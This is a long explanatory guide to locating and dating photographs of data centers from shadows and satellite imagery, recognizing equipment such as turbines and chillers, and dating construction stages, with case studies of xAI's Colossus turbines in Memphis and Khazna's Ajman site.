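Locating a drone camera also requires finding its height. If two objects appear directly above one another in a level picture, the line through them on the map also passes through the point beneath the drone. Two such lines cross at that point. The drone's height above a known object is the horizontal distance to the object times the tangent of the object's angle below the horizon. If the foot of a wall is 300 m away and 20 degrees below the horizon, the drone was 300 × tan(20°), or about 109 m, above it.

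AI models can speed up the search for a candidate location. In April 2025, in a comment that appears on Simon Willison's weblog, Eliot Higgins wrote that they had improved dramatically at placing and dating images since Bellingcat's tests in 2023. He compared them to an electric whisk, which does the job faster but doesn't remove the need to check the result. Models have improved a great deal since then. A location from a model still has to be checked for order, spacing and sightlines, just like one from a caption, but the check takes only minutes.

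### Identical halls and false matches

Repeated building designs help researchers recognize a new site from above, but they make a photograph harder to place. A picture of one of Amazon's standard halls might match Canton, Ridgeland or Indiana equally well, and on a campus with several identical halls, it might show any one of those halls.

If a company has built the same hall at 20 sites, a photograph that matches the hall's doors, roofline and chillers could have been taken at any of the 20. More matching details from the building add almost nothing, because they come from the same drawings, so the researcher needs details that differ between sites.

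Substations are useful for placing a photograph because the local grid determines where the power lines arrive and at what voltage, and the shape of the plot affects where the transformers can go. From the ground, a researcher can often count the transformers and steel frames and see which side the lines enter from. Older roads are also useful because their bends and junctions were there before the company arrived. The skyline helps where there are hills, but there is little of it to match on the plains around Abilene. Bellingcat's toolkit lists a web version of PeakVisor, a program originally for hikers, which overlays a terrain map on a photograph. The user adjusts the position, altitude, direction and angle of view until the terrain matches the photograph.

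If one site in five has a substation like the one in the photograph by chance, then on average about four of the 19 wrong sites will still match. Adding an equally common bend in the road reduces that average to 0.8, and a third equally common detail reduces it to 0.15. This calculation is valid only if the details are independent, so two features of the same standard substation count as one detail.

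Details like these also make it less likely that a picture is an AI fabrication. GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reports that the sign at a clinic's entrance and numerous other details in a video matched the real compound, while AI-generated videos from the same conflict typically lacked details specific to a place unless the place was famous. Matching details at a data center are likewise evidence that a picture wasn't invented from nothing, but they are much weaker evidence that it wasn't edited, since someone could add a row of turbines to a photograph of the real road and substation. Checking whether the turbines are real requires another image of them.

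The overhead image can be wrong as well. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a military facility near St. Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under pasted squares of fake forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings. When a photograph does not match a location that all the other evidence supports, another provider's imagery is worth checking before rejecting the location.

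### Reading a date from a shadow

Shadows shorten as the sun climbs, so a shadow gives the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon:

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

CyLab's *Shadow analysis #1* uses a garbage bin 107 cm tall that casts a 140 cm shadow. The ratio of height to shadow length is 0.76, so the sun's elevation is about 37 degrees. Only the ratio matters, so the researcher can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the object's height.

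According to Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021), that shortcut works only if the object and its shadow are roughly at right angles to the camera, the ground is level and the lens doesn't distort the picture too much. When the shadow runs toward or away from the camera, the researcher can instead mark its two ends on the overhead image and measure the distance there. This method also requires the object's real height. Some objects have a known height, such as a standard shipping container at 2.59 m, while a pole's height can be calculated from its shadow in a satellite image if the sun's elevation is known. In DroneXL's *How to geolocate drone videos* (2022), a telegraph pole casts a shadow of about 6.75 m in a satellite image taken with the sun at 52.8 degrees, which makes the pole about 8.9 m tall.

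The elevation depends on the place, the date and the time of day:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The sun's declination, the latitude at which it is directly overhead at noon, represents the date. It moves from 23.4° south in December to 23.4° north in June and back. The hour angle represents the time. It is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15° an hour.

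Conflict investigators usually know the date and want the hour. The page for Bellingcat's November 2026 course, by Macguire (2026), in *Introduction to Geolocation, Satellite Imagery Techniques & Chronolocation*, offers to teach people to prove the time of day of an airstrike from shadows. Someone dating a construction photograph often knows neither. The shadow's length gives one equation with two unknowns, so the researcher also needs its direction, which is easy to measure on the overhead image once the photograph has been placed. The sun's azimuth, its compass direction measured clockwise from north, is opposite to the shadow's. The declination is then

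sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin(elevation) + cos(latitude) × cos(elevation) × cos(azimuth)

Substituting the declination into the earlier equation gives the hour angle, and the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. The sun reaches each declination twice a year, once moving north and once moving south, so the length and direction of one shadow give a time of day and two possible dates.

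The simplest case is a shadow that points due north at a latitude of 32.5° N, which is Abilene's. The sun is due south, so it is solar noon, and the elevation equation reduces to

elevation = 90° − latitude + declination

If a 10 m pole casts a 5.2 m shadow, the tangent of the elevation is 10 / 5.2 and the elevation is 62.5 degrees. The declination is 62.5 − 90 + 32.5, or 5 degrees. The equations in *General Solar Position Calculations*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, give that declination on about April 3 and September 10. The equations are approximate, and in 2026 the closest dates were a day earlier. On April 3, solar noon in Abilene comes at about 1:43 p.m. clock time, because the city is far west in its time zone and on daylight saving time.

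The same method works for an afternoon shadow but takes more arithmetic. Suppose the pole's shadow is 8 m long and points 60 degrees east of north, so that the sun's azimuth is 240 degrees. The sun's elevation is then 51.3 degrees and its declination is 9.0 degrees, which fits about April 13 and August 30. The hour angle is 33 degrees, or 2 hours 13 minutes after solar noon, which in Abilene is a little after 3:50 p.m. on either date. A 2-degree error in the shadow's direction moves the date by two or three days and the time by three or four minutes.

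The effect of a measuring error on the estimated date depends heavily on the season. In the noon example, an error of 0.2 m in the shadow's length changes the sun's calculated elevation by 0.9 degrees. In early April the declination changes by almost 0.4 degrees a day, so the error moves the estimated date by two or three days. Around midsummer the declination hardly changes from day to day, so the same error leaves more than a month of possible dates.

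| Date and its partner | Noon shadow of a 10 m pole at 32.5° N | Effect of a 0.2 m error |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 and September 23 | 6.4 m | about 2 days either way |
| April 3 and September 10 | 5.2 m | 2 to 3 days either way |
| May 1 and August 12 | 3.2 m | 3 to 4 days either way |
| June 21 | 1.6 m | anything from June 3 to July 9 |
| December 21 | 14.8 m | anything from December 12 to 31 |

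An error of 0.2 m is fairly optimistic. The sun is a disk half a degree wide, so a shadow has no sharp end. The tip of the example pole's shadow fades out over about 12 cm. Sloping ground also changes the shadow's length. If the ground falls away from the pole by 5 percent along the shadow, the shadow is longer than on level ground, and the spring date comes out a day and a half too early.

Bellingcat's guide tests the method on a photograph of a man leaning on a fence in Jerusalem, taken on October 14, 2019. The shadow gave a time of 09:37, and the camera had recorded 09:43. At that hour, the sun's elevation changes by about 1 degree in six minutes. The guide treats the date as known, but if the time had been known instead, the same error would have shifted the estimated date by about four days. This is a single photograph, and it met all the guide's conditions. For a still from a video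 of an air strike in Yemen, which had no camera record to compare with, the guide gives a window of 15 minutes on either side.

Near the equator, the direction of the shadow matters even more. In Johor, Malaysia, at 1.4° N, the noon sun is in the north for about half the year and in the south for the rest. A researcher who knows only the length of a short noon shadow may have four dates to choose from instead of two.

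Most people use SunCalc, a free website, instead of doing the trigonometry by hand. The user picks a location on a map, enters the object's height and changes the date and time until the length and direction of the calculated shadow match the measured one. The partner date will match as well, so the user needs to keep going after finding the first match. Bellingcat's *Suncalc*, a page in its toolkit, describes the site as very accurate and attributes most errors to the measurements people enter.

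NOAA's printed formula for the azimuth has a stray minus sign, so a program that copies it puts the noon sun in Abilene due north. NOAA also has an online calculator, but according to its *Solar Calculation Details*, the agency no longer maintains the calculator and cannot certify solar positions for lawsuits, which matters if a photograph may become evidence in a permit dispute. The astronomy is rarely the main source of error in a date, though, because a ruler error of a few centimeters has a larger effect.

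Shadows can also help distinguish sites with identical halls. GIJN's *Using the Sun and Shadows for Geolocating Photos and Videos* recommends them for checking locations, and Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* describes a tool that takes the ratio of an object's height to its shadow, plus the date and time, and shows everywhere on Earth that matches. For a sun at 62.5 degrees, the matching places form a ring with a radius of about 3,000 km, and each degree of error in the sun's elevation adds about 110 km on either side. This is too imprecise to tell Canton from Ridgeland, but a noon shadow in a reliably dated photograph can easily separate Canton from Indiana, which is 5 to 9 degrees farther north and has a noon sun lower by the same amount.

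### Choosing between the two dates

Shadows look the same in April and September, so they can't show which month a photograph of a finished building was taken. During construction, the stage of the building usually shows which month is right, because five months of work separate the two.

There are satellite images of Khazna's site in Ajman from close to both dates in the noon example. (Ajman is farther south, so a 10 m pole there would cast a 3.7 m shadow at noon on those dates.) In the Federation of American Scientists' image from April 3, 2025, the foundations are unfinished and large stretches of ground at the eastern end are bare. By August 22, thin metal supports stand on the foundations, except in the easternmost part. A photograph showing metal supports over most of the hall was therefore taken in September, and one showing bare ground where the foundations should be was taken in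 April.

The construction stages should come from dated images rather than the company's statements. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Someone who believed the announcement could have dated the photograph of the metal supports to April, five months too early.

A shadow also doesn't reveal the year, because the sun follows practically the same path every April 3. Construction stage helps here too. If an overhead image from January 2025 shows an empty field where the photograph shows a hall, the photograph was taken later, which rules out April 2024. If the photograph appeared online in July 2025, that rules out September 2025 as well, leaving only April 2025.

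The method is less useful when the two dates are close together. A noon shadow that fits June 3 also fits July 9, and a building may not change much in five weeks. The method is also unreliable for equipment that can be removed. Colossus had 35 gas turbines in March 2025, but a satellite image from October 19 showed 12, so a photograph with a dozen turbines could come from before or after the peak. Foundations and steel frames are more reliable because builders rarely remove them.

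Two videos of the same place can show a gap in time even when neither has a firm date. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the sun in videos of a strike in Minab, Iran, to argue that time had passed between two sets of hits. The same comparison would test whether a company's "site tour" was filmed in one visit. Comparing shadows of the same pole also helps, because an error in the pole's height affects both measurements in the same way.

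### Upload times, metadata and other clues

A picture was taken no later than the date it appeared online, but it may be older. Exposing the Invisible's guide to drone footage mentions several old drone videos that recirculated within a single month. In 2026 the fact-checking organization Full Fact found that footage shared as strikes in Bahrain showed a building in Kyiv that a Russian missile had hit on the night of January 8–9. One version of the post also contained a clip that does appear to come from Bahrain. A compilation can mix places and dates, so a researcher has to check each shot separately.

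Even an honest construction video may include footage shot months before its release, such as spring footage in a film that comes out in the fall. Searching for earlier copies of an image can move its latest possible date back, but it can't show that the earliest copy found is the original. Many websites also display upload times in the viewer's time zone, which can shift the date by a day.

Metadata, when it exists, is better evidence of where and when an image was taken. A phone normally writes the date, time and often coordinates into the image file. Many social media platforms strip this information from posts, but it is more likely to survive if the photographer sends the original through a platform's file-transfer function. A researcher who can reach the photographer should ask for the original file and the pictures taken just before and after it.

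Metadata can be wrong because cameras can be set to the wrong date or time zone, and free software can rewrite the fields in seconds. Shadows can help check it. A clock that is off by an hour shifts the sun's expected position by 15 degrees of hour angle, and an hour is far larger than the six-minute error in Bellingcat's test. Shadows may also reveal a forged date when the time is unchanged, unless the forged date is near the true one or near the other day of the year when the sun follows nearly the same path.

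Weather records are better for ruling dates out than for confirming them. If the nearest station reported solid cloud all day, a photograph with crisp shadows probably comes from another day. A dry, sunny afternoon fits many days in a Texas summer, though snow on the ground in Abilene would narrow a winter to a few days. The station may also be at an airport many kilometers away, so its records may not show a summer storm that soaked the site. Sentinel-2 images help on days when the satellite passes, because they show the clouds over the site itself, though only in mid-morning.

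Cranes can help date a photograph or video if the researcher distinguishes the types. A tower crane on a fixed base may stay for months, so two overhead images can bracket its time on site. A mobile crane can leave the same afternoon, so its absence from a satellite image taken the next day is not evidence of when the photograph was taken. The angle of a crane's arm is useful only for matching two images taken at almost the same moment. Vehicles are weaker evidence than cranes. A truck model that went on sale in 2025 shows that a photograph was not taken in 2023, but a full parking lot mainly shows that people were at work that day.

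Published examples at data centers are scarce, and the clearest ones from 2026 each use only part of the method. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released high-resolution satellite images of damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, in Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg checked those images against independent ones from Sentinel-2 and found support for the claim that the sites had been hit, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to confirm the finer damage, but they provide a date and location that the Guards couldn't choose.

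In Vineland, New Jersey, reporters avoided the problem of placing and dating someone else's footage by flying a drone themselves. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) reports thermal footage of at least 45 of the 62 gas-powered generators running at DataOne's partly built data center, none of which had permits. State regulators later imposed a $1.07 million fine over the generators, according to *How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations* (Simon, 2026). The reporters presumably know the time of recording to the minute, but the August 27 article says only that the newsroom recorded the footage "last week", which leaves readers with a window of about seven days.

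## Recognizing equipment and matching it from image to image

After locating and dating an image, the analyst must identify the equipment in it. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an annotated satellite view of one site, has five labels: building, substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling. From above, most equipment under the last three labels looks like gray or white boxes that are easy to confuse.

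The table gives a rule for each kind of equipment. Many of the rules come from a guide by the Federation of American Scientists, which calls them guidelines because designs vary so much between companies and countries. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, since a factory or hospital may well have one of them.

| Feature | What to look for | Usual confusion | What separates them |
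|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building, flat pale roof, equipment around it or on top | Warehouse | A warehouse has truck docks and little else outside |
| Open substation | Gray slab, steel frames, box-shaped transformers | Switchyard | A switchyard generally has no transformers |
| Enclosed substation | Plain building where power lines or cables end | Store or office | The route of the lines, or a utility's map |
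| Backup generators | Long thin boxes in even rows beside a hall | Storage containers, batteries | Small exhaust stacks; stored containers move between images |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round stacks and square air inlets | Backup generators | Size, and the inlet beside each stack |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of many small fans | Generators, in a blurred image | An image of 30 cm or finer |
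| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | Air-cooled condensers | A permit or a photograph from the side |
| Rooftop cooling units | Boxes in regular rows across the whole roof | Ordinary air conditioning, skylights | Number and spacing |

Substations are easier to recognize when the sun is low, because their steel frames may be too thin to see but cast sharp shadows across the slab. Large transformers often have their own radiators and fans, so a fan inside the substation fence isn't evidence of server cooling.

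Enclosed substations are harder to recognize. Builders put them indoors for reasons that include heat, noise and the use of compact gas-insulated switchgear. The local utility's power station next to the Ajman site is a white-roofed rectangle that could pass for a small warehouse. Overhead lines that stop at a plain building are a good clue, but if the cables are buried, the analyst has to rely on documents. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists identified three open substations and could check two of them against a Google Earth image on which the city's utility had marked their positions.

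Gas turbines are easy to double-count because each has several visible parts. At Colossus, the stacks look like circles from above. Just north of them are the square gray air-inlet filters, and beyond those are pale shapes with curved shadows that resemble mushroom caps. The turbines stand in rows and all face the same way. The safest method is to count only one part, such as the inlet. Gas-fired piston engines, which some sites use for their main power, can look just like backup generators, so a unit's shape isn't enough to tell whether it supplies main or backup power.

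The number and size of the fans are the best clues to the type of cooling equipment, though fans sometimes appear only as dark holes. At Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit in a row of equipment and concluded that the units were air-cooled chillers. A few large fans usually indicate a cooling tower, but air-cooled condensers can have large fans too. Epoch AI once mistook condensers for towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Colossus has both chillers and towers, so identifying one row doesn't identify the rest. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious outdoor fans, so only the generators and substation distinguish them from warehouses.

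### Measuring height from a shadow

A stack and a fan both look like circles from directly above, but a tall stack casts a long shadow. The formula for ground photographs gives the sun's elevation from the time and place of the satellite image, though commercial images usually come with the elevation already calculated. On level ground, an object's height is the length of its shadow times the tangent of the sun's elevation. With the sun at 40 degrees, a hall that casts a 24 m shadow is 24 × 0.839, or about 20 m tall. Height can show whether a hall probably has one story or two, which roof area alone cannot.

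The main risk is measuring the shadow from the edge of the roof instead of the foot of the wall, where the shadow starts. The roof edge is often the most visible line in the image, but it leans away from the satellite. If the satellite is on the same side of the building as the sun, at an off-nadir angle of 20 degrees, the roof of a 20 m hall covers the first 7 m of the shadow. The analyst then measures 17 m instead of 24 m and calculates a height of 14 m. If the satellite is on the opposite side, the foot of the wall is visible, but measuring from the roof edge gives a height of 26 m.

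The table shows how much each mistake matters for this hall, with every other measurement correct.

| Mistake | Calculated height |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1 m |
| Shadow too long by one 30 cm pixel at each end | 20.6 m |
| Sun's elevation wrong by 1 degree | 19.4 or 20.9 m |
| Ignoring ground that falls away by 5 percent along the shadow | 21.4 m |
| Measuring square to the wall when the shadow runs 30 degrees off square | 17.4 m |
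| Measuring from the roof edge at 20 degrees off-nadir | 14 or 26 m |
| Time wrong by an hour in mid-morning (about 10 degrees of elevation) | 14 or 29 m |

The last row is a problem in Google Earth, which gives a date but usually no time. The analyst can instead use an object of known height in the same image, because shadow length on level ground is proportional to height. Here, a standard shipping container, 2.59 m tall, casts a 3.1 m shadow. The hall's shadow is 7.7 times as long, which again gives a height of about 20 m. But an error of one 30 cm pixel in measuring the container's shadow changes the result by 10 percent, so a taller reference object is better.

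### Matching units between dates

To compare equipment on two dates, the analyst first aligns the images on fixed points at ground level, as when correcting coordinates. The remaining error must be less than half the distance between neighboring units. Suppose ten generators stand in a row, 6 m apart center to center, and the newer image is shifted 8 m toward the tenth. Each generator then appears closest to the next one's old position. If the owner has removed the tenth generator, the first will appear to be missing instead.

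Rooftop units need a separate alignment, because the whole roof shifts in the image with the viewing angle. The corners of the same roof work well as fixed points, since they are at nearly the same height as the units and shift by about the same amount. If an analyst aligns the images using only road junctions, all the rooftop units may appear to have moved several meters.

The next step is to number every position where a unit stands or could stand, and to record for each image whether a unit there is present, absent or not visible. "Absent" should mean that the analyst can see bare ground or an empty concrete pad. If a hall, a cloud or deep shade covers the position, the entry should be "not visible".

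Here is an invented example with four generators:

| Unit | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | present |
| 2 | present | not visible | present |
| 3 | present | not visible | absent |
| 4 | absent | present | present |
| Units seen | 3 | 2 | 3 |

According to the individual records, unit 4 arrived between March and June, and unit 3 left at some point between March and September. Comparing only the totals would instead suggest that one generator left by June and another arrived by September. In June there were between two and four generators, because two units were recorded as present and two others were not visible but may still have been on site.

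Buildings appear to lean in satellite images taken at an angle, and this is a common cause of false drops in the equipment count. A 15 m tall hall seen from 20 degrees off-nadir hides a strip of ground about 5.5 m wide on its far side. A generator 3 m wide that stands 1 m from that wall disappears completely, then reappears when a satellite images the site from the other side.

The season also affects which equipment is visible. At the latitude of Memphis, a 15 m hall casts a noon shadow of about 3 m in late June and 24 m in late December, so a row of generators on its north side may be in sunlight in summer and in shade all winter. Brightening the dark part of the image often makes them visible. Snow can hide the edges of pale boxes, and a tree in leaf can cover a unit that was visible in February.

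Other false changes come from the image or from the analyst. Two chillers with a narrow gap between them may look separate at 30 cm resolution and merge into one at 50 cm. Spinning fans can leave colored smears, which Epoch AI took as a sign of operation at Chester, so the same fan may look different from one image to the next. A mobile turbine can take up more than one trailer, so an analyst who counts trailers and another who counts turbines will get different totals for a site that hasn't changed.

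Conversely, capacity can rise while the count stays the same, as when an owner replaces three small machines with three large ones. The record for each position should therefore include the unit's size and type.

### The turbines at Colossus

Turbines on trailers are hard to track with these methods because they can arrive or leave within days. The best-documented case is Colossus, which xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. xAI began installing gas turbines soon after local officials announced the project in June 2024. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, neighbors were the first to notice them. Outsiders had to count the turbines themselves because xAI didn't answer ProPublica's questions about how many there were.

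The first detailed count of xAI's turbines came from satellite images. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter to the Shelby County Health Department dated August 26, 2024, reports at least 18 turbines, and apparently three more that weren't yet operating. The satellite images showed the turbines seven months before the flight that produced the aerial photographs the Federation of American Scientists credits with discovering them. The Federation says only that satellite images could have done the same.

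Identifying the models was harder than counting them. A newspaper photograph taken from the property line showed that four were 16 MW SMT-130 turbines. For the 14 smaller ones, the letter cited only a press report that put them at 2.5 MW each, based on an X user's reading of satellite images. The letter warned that nobody had publicly verified this. At those sizes, the 18 turbines total 99 MW (4 × 16 + 14 × 2.5).

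The smaller turbines were probably about twice that size. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cites a later letter from the law center that gives a capacity of 105 MW for just 16 turbines in place by June 12, 2024. If those were the 14 small turbines and two large ones of 16 MW each, each small one had (105 − 32) / 14, or 5.2 MW. The 18 turbines in August would then have had about 137 MW, so the capacity estimate could be more than a quarter too low even if the count was correct.

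Aerial photographs taken for the law center on March 31, 2025, show 35 turbines. Whether that was too many depends on how many xAI had permission for, and published accounts misstate that number. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would make 35 a clear breach. Data Center Dynamics also reported that xAI already had permission for 15.

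The regulator's statements contradict them. On August 1, 2024, the county answered a records request by relaying the health department's statement that it had no construction or operating applications for the address. Nine days later, the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported, citing the department, that the turbines had no air permit. Citing the permit, Pallone says that xAI applied for 15 turbines on January 3, 2025, and that the department issued the permit on July 2. The Tri-State Defender gives the same issue date and number, citing the department's announcement. xAI had a pending application but no permits when the photographer flew over.

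The dispute was therefore about whether xAI needed permits. The health department said the temporary turbines were exempt, though Pallone complains that the department never specified which exemption applied. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker who defended the 35 turbines by saying that temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center replied that the federal exemption for movable engines excludes any engine covered by certain federal emission standards. Those standards apply to turbines with a heat input above 10 million British thermal units an hour, and an SMT-130 takes in about 155 million. At a June 2025 news conference, the center's lawyer added that more than 364 days had passed in any case (Fortune, 2025).

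The law center has the stronger argument. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote that it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, in a passage the NAACP quotes. The local air board never settled the question. In December 2025 it voted 6 to 1 to end an appeal over the permit, according to the Tri-State Defender, and the law center says the board dismissed the case as moot.

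xAI's position is that it has complied with all the applicable laws. In a statement to WREG in July 2025, the company said it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines at the site and that the only ones operating were those under the permit. It called the law center's appeal baseless and politically driven. In a later lawsuit over turbines in Mississippi, the company has argued, by Pallone's account, that turbines on trailers are mobile sources.

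The images show a large decline over 2025, though they can't show the day on which xAI disconnected a machine.

| Date | Evidence | Turbines on site | Turbines under permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Satellite images | at least 18 | 0 |
| March 31, 2025 | Aerial photographs | 35 | 0 |
| July 1, 2025 | Satellite image | at least 24 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Social media post | 12 | 15 |
| October 19, 2025 | Satellite image | 12 | 15 |

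*Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025) gives the July count and compares it with the 15 turbines in the new permit. The image shows that at least nine of the turbines on site would have to be removed or operate under the disputed exemption. It was taken the day before the health department issued the permit, so it can't show a breach.

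The totals also hide some turbine arrivals and removals. In June, the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) described new satellite images in which some smaller turbines were gone and three larger ones had arrived. If the larger ones were 16 MW machines, xAI could have removed nine of the smaller ones without losing capacity.

A September social media post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*, gives the October count some support by also listing 12 turbines at Colossus, all SMT-130s. The Federation of American Scientists takes the 12 turbines as a sign that xAI is keeping to its permit. Twelve is under the limit, but the count doesn't show whether these are the turbines the permit covers or whether they have the pollution controls the health department described.

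The photographs from March 31 show at least 35 turbines at the site, but not how many were running. In April, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were. Thermal images taken for the law center later that month showed more than 30 running. A count of installed turbines can also overstate how many are running. In Southaven, Mississippi, more than a dozen of the 27 turbines xAI installed for its second data center were running, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

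Counting the turbines also can't establish what they are for, because the same machine on the same pad could supply backup or continuous power. The Greater Memphis Chamber describes the 15 permitted turbines as emergency backup, while the law center says the permit lets them run around the clock.

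## Dating construction phases from a series of images

A data hall stays in place and is built in much the same order everywhere, so a researcher with images from several dates can work out when each stage began. The precision depends mostly on the time between images. Trailer-mounted turbines, by contrast, can arrive and leave between two satellite passes.

### The stages and their visible signs

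The table follows the order of stages in the Federation of American Scientists' guide. The last column is a rough judgment for a hall at least 100 m long.

| Stage | Visible sign from above | Image needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Vegetation gone, bare soil, vehicle tracks | 10 m |
| Layout | Perimeter road or fence, outlines of the halls | 10 m for the road, finer for a fence |
| Foundations | Large flat rectangles with straight edges | 10 m for a whole slab |
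| Steel frame | Grid of thin lines on the slab, with sharp shadows | 50 cm or finer |
| Roof | One even, often pale surface over the grid | 10 m |
| Cladding | Walls close up | An angled image or a photograph from the ground |
| Cooling and substation | Boxes with fans, transformers inside a fence | 50 cm, or 30 cm to count small fans |
| Commissioning | Few new features; builders' yards empty | Thermal images or drone video |

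Construction stages overlap because crews often build a long hall from one end to the other. A date for "steel" could refer to the first column or the last, which may go up months apart. A researcher has to choose a definition for each stage, such as "a roof covers more than half the hall" for roofing, and apply it to every image.

Late stages are the hardest to date from above. SynMax's *The Unseen Progress* describes two halls at Google's Council Bluffs campus in Iowa as probably complete but not yet fully energized, on the grounds that their parking lots were unfinished and not fully in use. An unfinished parking lot is reasonable evidence that the builders haven't left, but much weaker evidence about the power supply.

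Using fewer stages is safer with ordinary images. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues) describes SMART, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that develops software to follow heavy construction from space. SMART started with more phases, but annotators couldn't reliably distinguish many of them, so the program settled on four: no activity, site preparation, active construction and post-construction. In a check on 50 sites, two independent sets of annotators showed substantial agreement on the phases.

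Groups that track data centers concentrate on a few construction events. Epoch AI dates the start of clearing, the completion of roofs and the end of construction. SynMax uses clearing, the first structure and completion.

### Dating intervals and durations

A feature's dating interval runs from the last image in which it is absent to the first in which it is present. At Khazna's site in Ajman, the outline of the perimeter is absent on May 3, 2024 and present on October 14. Based on those two images alone, the perimeter appeared sometime within a 164-day interval. The midpoint is July 24, but recording only that date would omit the uncertainty of 82 days on either side.

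The earlier image must be good enough to show the feature if it were there. Not seeing a fence in an image with 10 m resolution is not evidence that the fence is missing, and treating it as evidence can put the true date outside the interval.

Sometimes the images don't set an earliest possible start date. The image from May 3 already has two fenced construction yards in it, so some kind of work had started by then, but the image doesn't show whether it started in April or the previous winter.

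To find how long a phase took, a researcher combines two dating intervals. If the start lies between s1 and s2 and the finish lies between f1 and f2, then

shortest duration = f1 − s2

longest duration = f2 − s1

The shortest possible duration runs from the latest possible start to the earliest possible finish, and the longest runs from the earliest possible start to the latest possible finish. The uncertainty in the duration is the sum of the widths of the start and finish intervals.

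Suppose the researcher wants the time from Ajman's perimeter to its roof. On August 22, 2025, metal supports were still visible on the foundations, with no roof over them. By November 13, the roof was well advanced. The work therefore took between 312 days (October 14, 2024 to August 22, 2025) and 559 days (May 3, 2024 to November 13, 2025), or about 10 to 18 months. The 247-day range is the sum of the perimeter's 164-day interval and the roof's 83-day interval.

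These are hard limits if the researcher has read the images correctly. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because each requires both events to fall at the edge of their intervals. If every day in each interval is equally likely and the two events are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that the duration was between 349 and 522 days. But builders don't choose dates at random, so the hard limits are better to publish.

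When phases follow each other closely, the two dating intervals may overlap, and the formula for the shortest duration can give a negative number. The shortest possible duration is then zero, because a phase can't finish before it starts. In practice, this means the images are too far apart in time to measure the phase.

### Filling the gaps between sharp images

Sharp images of a given site are rare unless somebody orders them. Goldberg and colleagues list gaps of one to six months between WorldView images, which have pixels of 30 to 50 cm, and 5 to 10 days between Sentinel-2 images. Planet's satellites provide daily images with pixels of 3 to 5 m.

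A researcher can use a sharp image to identify a feature and the free, coarser images to date it. At Ajman, for example, the Sentinel-2 image of October 14, 2024 shows a dark line inside the perimeter that could be almost any disturbance of the ground. A sharper Google Earth image taken 33 days later shows that the line is the beginning of a paved road. The researcher can then search the free images for the first one that shows the line.

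Sentinel-2 passes every five days, so it had about 32 opportunities to photograph the site between May 3 and October 14. A researcher can date the perimeter without checking every image. If it is absent from the middle image, it appeared in the second half of the period, and the researcher next checks the middle of that half. If the images are clear, six at most are enough to narrow the interval from 164 days to five. Ajman's summers are nearly cloudless, so these free images could probably have provided much of that improvement. This method only works for features that remain once they appear.

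Clouds widen the interval by more than one might expect. If a share p of the passes is clear, and each pass is independent of the others, then

average gap between clear images = 5 days / p

average dating interval = 5 days × (2 − p) / p

The second figure is larger because long gaps cover more of the calendar, so an event is more likely to fall in one.

| Share of passes that are clear | Average gap | Average dating interval |
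|---|---|---|
| All | 5 days | 5 days |
| One half | 10 days | 15 days |
| One third | 15 days | 25 days |
| One sixth | 30 days | 55 days |

The last two rows correspond to the mission's aim of a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa. Actual intervals can be longer because cloudy days cluster. A roof installed during a wet winter may be datable only to within two or three months, even though the satellite passed overhead a dozen or more times.

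Radar can help date construction during cloudy periods. If Sentinel-1 images the site every six days, a new steel frame should show up within a week or so of going up, and the dates of the radar images before and after it appears can replace the wider range left by cloud. The researcher should compare images from the same orbit, because a building's echoes change with the viewing direction even if the building hasn't changed. Radar is better at showing that something changed than at showing what changed, so clear optical images from before and after the cloudy period are still necessary. This approach is based on how radar works and needs testing on data centers with known construction dates.

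None of this helps much with dating chillers, because the precision depends on how often someone buys a sharp image. Two evenly spaced images within a 90-day gap would narrow the interval to 30 days.

### Khazna's announcements and the images of Ajman

*Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (Cabral, 2024) dates Khazna's announcement of the Ajman project to October 14, 2024, while the Federation gives October 15. The announcement, reproduced in EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE's first AI-optimised data center* (2024), describes a 100,000 m² facility with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Images can be used to check three of its statements: that Khazna had already broken ground, that it would finish in 15 months, and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

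| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Google Earth | Two fenced yards and some storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | Sentinel-2 | Perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| October 14, 2024 | Khazna | Ground broken, operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | Google Earth | The dark line is a road under construction |
| April 3, 2025 | Google Earth | Foundations unfinished, bare ground in the east |
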